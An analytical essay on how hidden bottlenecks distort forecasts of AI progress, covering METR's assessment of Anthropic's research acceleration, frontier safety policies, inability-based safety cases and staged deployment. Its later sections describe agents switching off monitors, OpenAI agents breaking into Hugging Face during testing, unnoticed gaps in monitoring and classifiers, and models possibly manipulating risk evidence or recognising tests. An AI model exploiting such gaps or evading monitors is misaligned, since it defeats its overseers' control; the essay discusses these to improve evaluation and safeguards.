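The owner of the bracket workshop could forecast output wrongly in two ways. If better saws had raised output from 6 brackets a day to 8 and then to 10, she might expect a saw that can cut 100 a day to raise output to 100. Once the drill limits output to 14, she might expect it to stay there permanently, although she could buy a second drill within the month.

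### A worked forecast

Suppose developers are about to fix an AI agent's worst weakness. The fix will multiply the work the agent completes by 10 if no other limit binds, and by 2 if a masked bottleneck does. A forecaster gives the tenfold gain a 30 percent chance. Her median forecast is then a factor of 2, and her mean is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, although 4.4 is not a possible outcome. If she had ignored masked bottlenecks, she would have confidently forecast a factor of 10. Accounting for them makes her forecast lower and much less certain.

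The uncertainty grows when she forecasts three such fixes in a row. The fixes might run into hidden limits independently, or one weakness, such as poor judgement about which results matter, might hold back all three.

| Fixes that gain the full factor of 10 | Total gain | Chance if independent | Chance if one weakness affects all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 34.3% | 70% |
| One | 40 | 44.1% | 0% |
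| Two | 200 | 18.9% | 0% |
| Three | 1,000 | 2.7% | 30% |

When the limits share one weakness instead of being independent, the median gain falls from 40 to 8 and the mean rises from 85 to 306.

A forecast also depends on how long a limit will last. If the developers in the single-fix example have an even chance of removing the masked bottleneck within a year, the chance of a tenfold gain by then is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. The mean gain rises from 4.4 to 7.2, and the median rises from 2 to 10. A moderate change in a forecaster's view of one limit can therefore change her median a lot.

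### Why limits might keep appearing

Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the hardest remaining problems would determine AI's effect on the economy. Their essay in The Gradient, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, imagines an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. Writing 100 times faster might only double this economy, because an opinion piece is a poor substitute for a building. Amdahl's law gives almost the same answer, a factor of 1.98, if writing starts as half of the economy.

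They apply the same reasoning to research. If AI can summarise papers instantly but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes, the pipetting limits how fast the research can go. They quote economists who model the production of ideas and conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

The essay also lists possible next limits, and the technical ones have not stopped progress so far. It cites a warning that high-quality training text might run out by 2026, and an analysis that called another tenfold increase in computation impractical. The size of single training runs may have stopped growing for a while. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run since GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, though they were very unsure. But developers also improved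 models by using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting models compute for longer before answering, and building better agents around them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found in October that all of these methods were still working, and so was the initial training on large amounts of text.

The economic hurdles the essay describes are harder to get around this way. Housing, energy, transport and health care make up over a third of American GDP, and the essay cites writers who blame regulation and complex physical processes for these sectors' slow growth. Better models do not directly remove either obstacle. Ramani and Wang were forecasting economic growth, so fast progress in AI research would not by itself prove them wrong.

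#### Research that cannot run in parallel

AI research may have its own masked bottleneck. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams doing identical work make the same discovery twice. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

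Trammell calls the ability to use all the researchers at once "parallelization technology". In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology, so the two are strict complements, as in the workshop.

He describes two obstacles in AI research. The first is that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster technology shortens a sequence of dependent computations. The second is that researchers need to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results, which is difficult for a million AI agents working at the same time.

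Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, past growth cannot show how many researchers a field could use at once, just as the workshop's sales record could not show the drill's capacity. Yet forecasters use past growth to argue that automated research will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

The result depends on how quickly parallelization improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, though more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

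Researchers have barely studied which of these is right, but Trammell suggests an experiment. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Beyond some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far that point can move.

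### Why limits might fall quickly

People work on whatever is holding them back. The engineers Rosenberg wrote about did this with machines, and the companies Chen and Stratton studied moved labour from coding to review. A forecaster who sees a limit today should expect many more people working on it next year.

Unlike the workshop's new saw, which could not drill, AI can also help with the next limit. A model that writes code can also review code, plan experiments or improve the software that coordinates other agents. Trammell cites Anthropic's teams of agents as an example of parallelization technology. He expects a large one-time increase in how many agents can work together, because new agents can start with the same knowledge and share their logs, without years of training. Agents may also become better at choosing what to study, which would speed up research even if their number stayed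 the same.

This argument is strongest for limits that people can remove by thinking or writing software, and weaker for limits that require building a power station, running a clinical trial or changing the law. Data-centre companies knew in 2024 that electricity would be their next problem, but still ran short in 2025.

### What eight times as much code implies

AI research is a useful test of both arguments because much of it happens on computers and AI companies are eager to automate it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, asked how much more research this implies.

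He estimates researcher uplift, U, the factor by which a researcher's total useful output has grown. An uplift of 3 means that AI helps as much as if she did everything three times as fast. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. If M is the increase in code and β the original share of time spent coding, an elasticity of 1 gives

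U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

For other elasticities, Kwa assumes researchers divide their time between coding and everything else in whatever way gets the most research done. Kwa then asks how much faster coding must have become for them to produce eight times as much code.

| Elasticity | Speedup in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
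| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which leaves them a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speedup produces the same increase in code. The cancellation is partly luck, since it is closest when code has grown by a factor of about 7.4.

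Kwa's calculation rules out strict complements. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, researchers could at most double their other work, even if coding took no time. They would need only twice as much code, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much.

Kwa also thinks it reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17 percent of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. By the same formulas, the value of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to autocomplete would mean that coding is about 270 times as fast and takes 1.5 percent of researchers' time. The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because Demirer and colleagues applied theirs separately at each stage from code to release and assumed that people did not move between stages.

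#### Limited computing power

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace.

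Computing power is a known next bottleneck here, but only a partial one, because the formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. Kwa puts the growth in computing power at threefold a year, which would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even without help from AI.

#### Wordy and low-value code

AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, ten programmers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines (95 percent confidence interval) on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa uses a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. He also assumes that AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. With both corrections, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

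Researchers may also write code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one quick check. Such work makes people look faster without adding much value. For reasons like this, METR (2026) tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey on AI use. People may also write more code because it has become more fun.

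This last point could also weaken the argument against strict complements. Kwa infers that extra code is useful from researchers' choice to write it. But if the real limit is judgement about what to try, researchers could still write and merge eight times as much code with little effect on research.

Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters. He also assumed that AI helps only with code. If it made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. He settles on an uplift of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

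The estimate is sensitive to the combined effect of several small corrections. If the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is worth almost nothing, then useful code has grown 2.7-fold, the uplift is 1.6, and research is only 1.3 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR measured how fast the models were improving, so it did not have to infer research output from lines of code.

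The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the later rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

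METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

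#### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computation in training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
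2. Researchers need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup, which is a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, so the two numbers are consistent, but both are very uncertain. They are also far above Kwa's 2.8, which covers only help with coding and dates from the spring. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a few months, or something else caused part of the acceleration.

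*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that the other cause is computing power for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train the models did not explain the acceleration, but experiments also need computing power, and a company has a strong reason to give researchers more of it when they become more productive. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when computing power for experiments is counted.

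Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experimental computing power both rise to 1.9 times their usual level, research becomes 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 1.42 times as fast, providing 47 percent of that gain. If this is roughly what happened at Anthropic, the company can maintain the acceleration only by continuing to add chips.

#### No bottleneck in sight

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR may have had good evidence about particular limits, such as Anthropic's future chip supply. But smooth past progress is weak evidence that no bottleneck lies ahead, because a masked bottleneck would not have affected that progress.

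### Forecasts made after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Five days after METR's assessment, the group moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80 percent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

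They forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect this "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
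| Extend growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out two important possibilities, that a new limit will slow the trend and that AI will speed it up further. The full model does include further automation. Selecting the runs that match METR's estimate favours runs in which the model's limits are weak, which is reasonable if the estimate is right. But no run can include a limit that the model lacks, and Trammell notes that forecasters' models have so far left out parallelization.

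The result also depends on the choice of 1.7. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which would not surprise METR, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.24. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that the next limit lies outside AI research, for example in collecting data from other fields. Such a limit could stay masked until AI has mastered AI research, so acceleration at Anthropic is little evidence against it.

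A forecast about virtually all tasks also depends mostly on the slowest fields. If AI had a 90 percent chance of beating the experts in each of 20 fields by some year, and those chances were independent, its chance of beating them in all 20 would be only 12 percent. Progress in one field usually helps in others, so the real chance would be higher.

### Which way earlier forecasts went wrong

Most recent forecasts expected limits to slow AI down more than they did. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also predicted too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026, which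 he got by continuing existing trends, were also too low, so a forecast can fall short even without assuming a limit, because the trend sometimes speeds up.

Older forecasts erred in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI training with biological brains. A 2023 revision that allowed for AI improving itself moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. According to the essay, even 2043 now seems late.

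Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. The scenario had models scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Faults in the benchmark may explain part of that shortfall, since a test that rejects correct solutions limits scores once models can solve most of the problems.

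The largest miss was in the predicted speedup of AI research. According to Second Thoughts, the group once estimated the speedup at only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted by then. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought it was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, the same prediction went from much too fast to too slow within a year. In between, the group changed its dates more cautiously. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one forecaster's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little.

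A forecast can also underestimate AI progress on benchmarks while overestimating it in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks AI can complete inside those companies with 80 percent success. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those from the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

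Benchmarks might leave out steps that limit AI in real projects, such as working out what an unclear request means. Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR studied a different company and mostly measured progress on tasks with clear answers.

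## What masked bottlenecks mean for the timing of safety measures

An AI developer that is wrong about the next limit may have a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready, because safeguards can take months to build. Large developers try to prevent this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their safety policies call for stronger safeguards.

### What the policies require

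OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. At the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

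Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets thresholds for AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, that could sabotage an organisation relying on it, or that could greatly speed up research. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry measures are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

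In the approach Shah and colleagues described in 2025, Google DeepMind tests whether a model has a dangerous capability and adds safeguards if it does. Evaluators turn each capability threshold into a score on a set of tasks, and the company uses forecasts of when a model will reach that score to decide when to start preparing.

These policies leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score describes an older version. Most companies scored near zero on commitments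 to look for risks they had not already identified, which was one of the weakest areas and matters a lot for hidden limits.

### When only one step is failing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The simplest kind is an inability argument, in which the developer shows that the model cannot do the dangerous task. Anthropic accepts that an early safety case about sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible.

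Suppose the dangerous task is to steal a company's customer records. An agent has to break into the network, find the records and copy them out without setting off an alarm. It breaks in on 2 percent of attempts, and succeeds at each of the other two steps 90 percent of the time when it reaches them. Its overall success rate is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162, or about 1.6 percent. If a better tool raises the rate for breaking in to 90 percent, the overall rate rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73 percent.

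Another agent might have the same overall score because it is mediocre at everything:

| | Break in | Find records | Copy them out | Whole task | Whole task if it breaks in 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failing step | 2% | 90% | 90% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Three weak steps | 25.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

An evaluator who looks only at success on the whole task cannot tell these agents apart, although one of them would become dangerous if a single step were repaired. In 100 runs, that agent would get into the network about twice. There is a 13 percent chance that it would never get in, so the runs would not test the later steps. There is a 20 percent chance that it would never complete the task, and the evaluator could then correctly report, with 95 percent confidence, that the true success rate is below about 3 percent. That limit would hold for the agent with its present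 tools, but it would be far too low a week later if the failing step had been repaired by then.

Developers usually hope that removing one limit will allow a large improvement before the next limit takes effect, just as the owner of the bracket workshop wanted room for output to rise well beyond what her old saw allowed. When the task is dangerous, that room for improvement is the problem, and a second limit provides some protection by restricting it.

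Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption only partly helps with masked bottlenecks. If the agent's success rate at breaking in rose gradually from 2 to 5 to 10 percent, its overall success would rise in proportion, and regular tests would show it. But success at a particular task can jump even while general capabilities improve smoothly, when someone supplies the one thing that was missing.

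#### People can do the missing step

People can remove a bottleneck without improving the AI. A criminal with a stolen password can let the agent into the network and leave the rest to it. The same model then succeeds 81 percent of the time.

METR raised a related problem in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR replied that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. People would still do the steps that the AI could not.

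METR also thought that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The lack of reports is more reassuring about what people could do with the model that spring than about what they could do with it after a better tool came out.

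Inability arguments also weaken as models improve. By the summer, models scored near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models score that high, a test cannot show that they lack the ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

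### What a model would do if it could

Inability hides something else as well. A model that cannot carry out a harmful action gives little evidence about whether it would.

Suppose developers give an agent routine maintenance work on a test network, where a careless setting lets it switch off its monitor. They run the test 1,000 times, and the agent never switches the monitor off. If they count all 1,000 runs, they can be 95 percent confident that it would do so less than 0.3 percent of the time.

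But suppose the agent noticed the setting in only five of those runs. Then only those five tested whether it would switch off the monitor, and five clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent. An agent that switches off the monitor in one of every five runs where it notices the setting would still have about a one in three chance of five clean runs. If the next version has the same inclination but notices the setting in 900 of 1,000 runs, it will switch off the monitor about 180 times.

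Evaluators should record failed attempts because they are much more informative than no attempt. An agent that tries to switch off its monitor but gets the command wrong has shown what it is inclined to do. But an agent that recognises it would fail or be caught may not try, leaving no evidence of the inclination.

Stelling and colleagues describe two arguments a developer can make once it can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm. It can argue that safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (an alignment argument). Both require evidence from models capable of causing the harm. A developer that collected most of its evidence on weaker models will have little of what it needs when it has to switch arguments.

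#### Safeguards with gaps nobody had noticed

The same is true of safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. After the incident, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level.

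The gap in coverage existed before July. It probably had little effect while agents were too weak to take much advantage of it, which would make it a masked weakness in OpenAI's safeguards.

A safeguard that raises no alarms is hard to interpret for the same reason. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap it had failed to notice for eleven months in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. A company cannot tell from the lack of alarms alone whether anyone tried to get through such a gap.

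Developers can look for these gaps early by giving their testers advantages that real attackers don't have yet. Shah and colleagues suggest telling a red team, a group that attacks the system to test it, exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the safeguards to make the attack easier. For the maintenance agent, developers could point out the careless setting in every run, so that all 1,000 runs count. But the agent may take the hint as permission, or work out that it is in a test.

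Under Anthropic's policy, assessors at the threshold for automated research should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, because by then those systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment.

### Ways to act before the limit falls

Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers leave a safety margin by acting when a model gets close to a threshold, because dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical abilities and required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology.

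It is harder to say how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to specify a precise buffer. Masked limits make the problem worse, because the useful margin is the distance from the threshold after the most likely repair. If the threshold for stealing the customer records is 20 percent success, the agent at 1.6 percent looks very safe, since it is below the threshold by a factor of 12. After the repair it succeeds 73 percent of the time, which leaves no margin.

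Retesting detects a jump in capability after it happens. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment every three months, but switched to every six after finding that the shorter interval pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. Under its current policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

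These extra analyses depend on a new model, but Stelling and colleagues note that better software around an unchanged model may also call for new safeguards. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system that automatically rewrites an agent's harness, the software around its model. Using a model whose weights anyone can download, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. The company that trained such a model may never learn that somebody has built a better harness for it. Riegler and colleagues would therefore make whoever builds the harness responsible for assessing the whole system, though current regulation does not clearly cover that role.

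Evaluators can also make the likely repair themselves in advance, using the methods for testing later steps separately. If they let the agent into the network, it should steal the records in about 81 of 100 runs, compared with one or two without help. They would learn about the danger before anyone built the better tool. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic asked for something similar but weaker, an informal estimate of how further training and research would change a model's results on the same tasks.

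Testing an agent with help past a bottleneck is most useful when safeguards are slow to build. Suppose they take six months, and the developer estimates a 30 percent chance that somebody will solve the break-in problem within that time. If the developer doesn't start building until a retest shows the jump in capability, it has a 30 percent chance of needing safeguards it doesn't have, possibly for months. There would be much less reason to hurry if the agent had stolen the records in only one run out of 100 even after being let in. The test can still mislead if the help differs from what a real tool would provide.

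### Anthropic's decision to act on expected progress

The remaining option is to act on a forecast. Anthropic's policy allows this for its threshold on automated research. One way to meet the threshold is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the previous rate, where automated research plausibly accounts for a large part of the change and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

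At twice the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the rate makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of the stock market filing that contains the statement. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

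Zinner explains that waiting for observations is risky because a benchmark trend can show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

It may have happened with this threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from the company's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.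 If it had been, the company recognised this almost four months late. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's wider assessment of research at Anthropic that the company was already past it.

Developers gain time by adopting safety measures based on what they expect, but outsiders cannot easily check their reasons. In its filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them. A forecast that extends a trend can also miss a masked bottleneck.

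The decision has modest direct consequences. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security research. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal for biological weapons classifiers on 6 October, five weeks before the decision.

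The policy does not require a pause. Anthropic commits to delaying development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up, though it may pause in other cases. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It is unclear whether that duty applies yet, because Anthropic met the threshold based on expectations and does not think its newest released model has crossed it.

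### Releasing a system in stages

When the possible harms are less severe, developers can release a system in stages and count its errors. In a Utah pilot, for example, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the AI's first decisions as it makes them, then review a larger number of later decisions after they are made.

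In a similar pilot, an AI could prescribe acne treatments to new patients from a short list of creams and other skin products. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the prescriptions after they are issued, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

Suppose the AI makes a serious error with a fraction r of patients, independently from one patient to the next. The chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5 percent and solve for r:

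r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

After 100 patients without a serious error, the serious error rate is probably below 3 percent. After 500, it is probably below 0.6 percent. The stages therefore make sense, because physicians stop approving each prescription in advance once they have ruled out a very high error rate, and stop checking every case once they have ruled out a moderate one.

The weekly samples are a much weaker check. If physicians look at 20 cases a week and the error rate rises to 1 percent, a given week's sample has an 18 percent chance of containing an error. On average, they would see the first error after five or six weeks.

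All these figures hold only if physicians spot every serious error. If they miss half, the limits double, to about 6 percent and 1.2 percent. Who does the checking also matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Utah has begun an independent review.

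#### Why new treatments restart the count

Suppose the acne AI has a clean record after 500 patients and the state then lets it prescribe tablets. Tablets can react badly with other medicines a patient takes, which is rarely a problem with creams. If the AI is poor at checking for such reactions, the earlier restriction on tablets masked this weakness. The clean record is no evidence that the AI can check for them, because none of the 500 patients got tablets.

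If one in five of the next 500 patients gets tablets, there will be 100 relevant cases. If there are no errors in those cases, we will again be able to conclude only that the error rate for tablets is below 3 percent. Someone who pooled all 1,000 patients would put it below 0.3 percent, a bound ten times too low.

Doctronic's pilot in Utah requires a physician to check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the physician finds no errors, that limits the error rate to about 1.2 percent in every class. If Utah had required 250 checks in total, spread evenly over ten classes, the same result would have left the rate in any single class as high as 11 percent.

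The count should also restart with each new version of the AI, because a new version can be better at one step and worse at later ones. In the security exercises, the newer Gemini model was better than the older one at finding information but much worse at the steps after it.

Counting errors does not work for catastrophes, because a developer would need about three million uses without one to show that the chance is below one in a million per use. AI companies therefore widen access in stages, as well as gradually increasing the number of uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes running models in sealed environments during research, then under close monitoring inside the company, and releasing them to the public only with further protections. Each stage gives the model new opportunities, so good behaviour in one is limited evidence of good behaviour in the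 next.

### The cost of acting early

Early safeguards are expensive, and some will guard against risks that never arise because the limit preventing them is never removed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the monitored computation.

The first version of Anthropic's policy set one trigger too early. It required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and operate independently at a certain level. In 2024 the company decided that this level of ability did not justify the safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests.

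Competition makes it harder for a company to pause until its safeguards are ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures its risk against its competitors', they can all lower their standards together.

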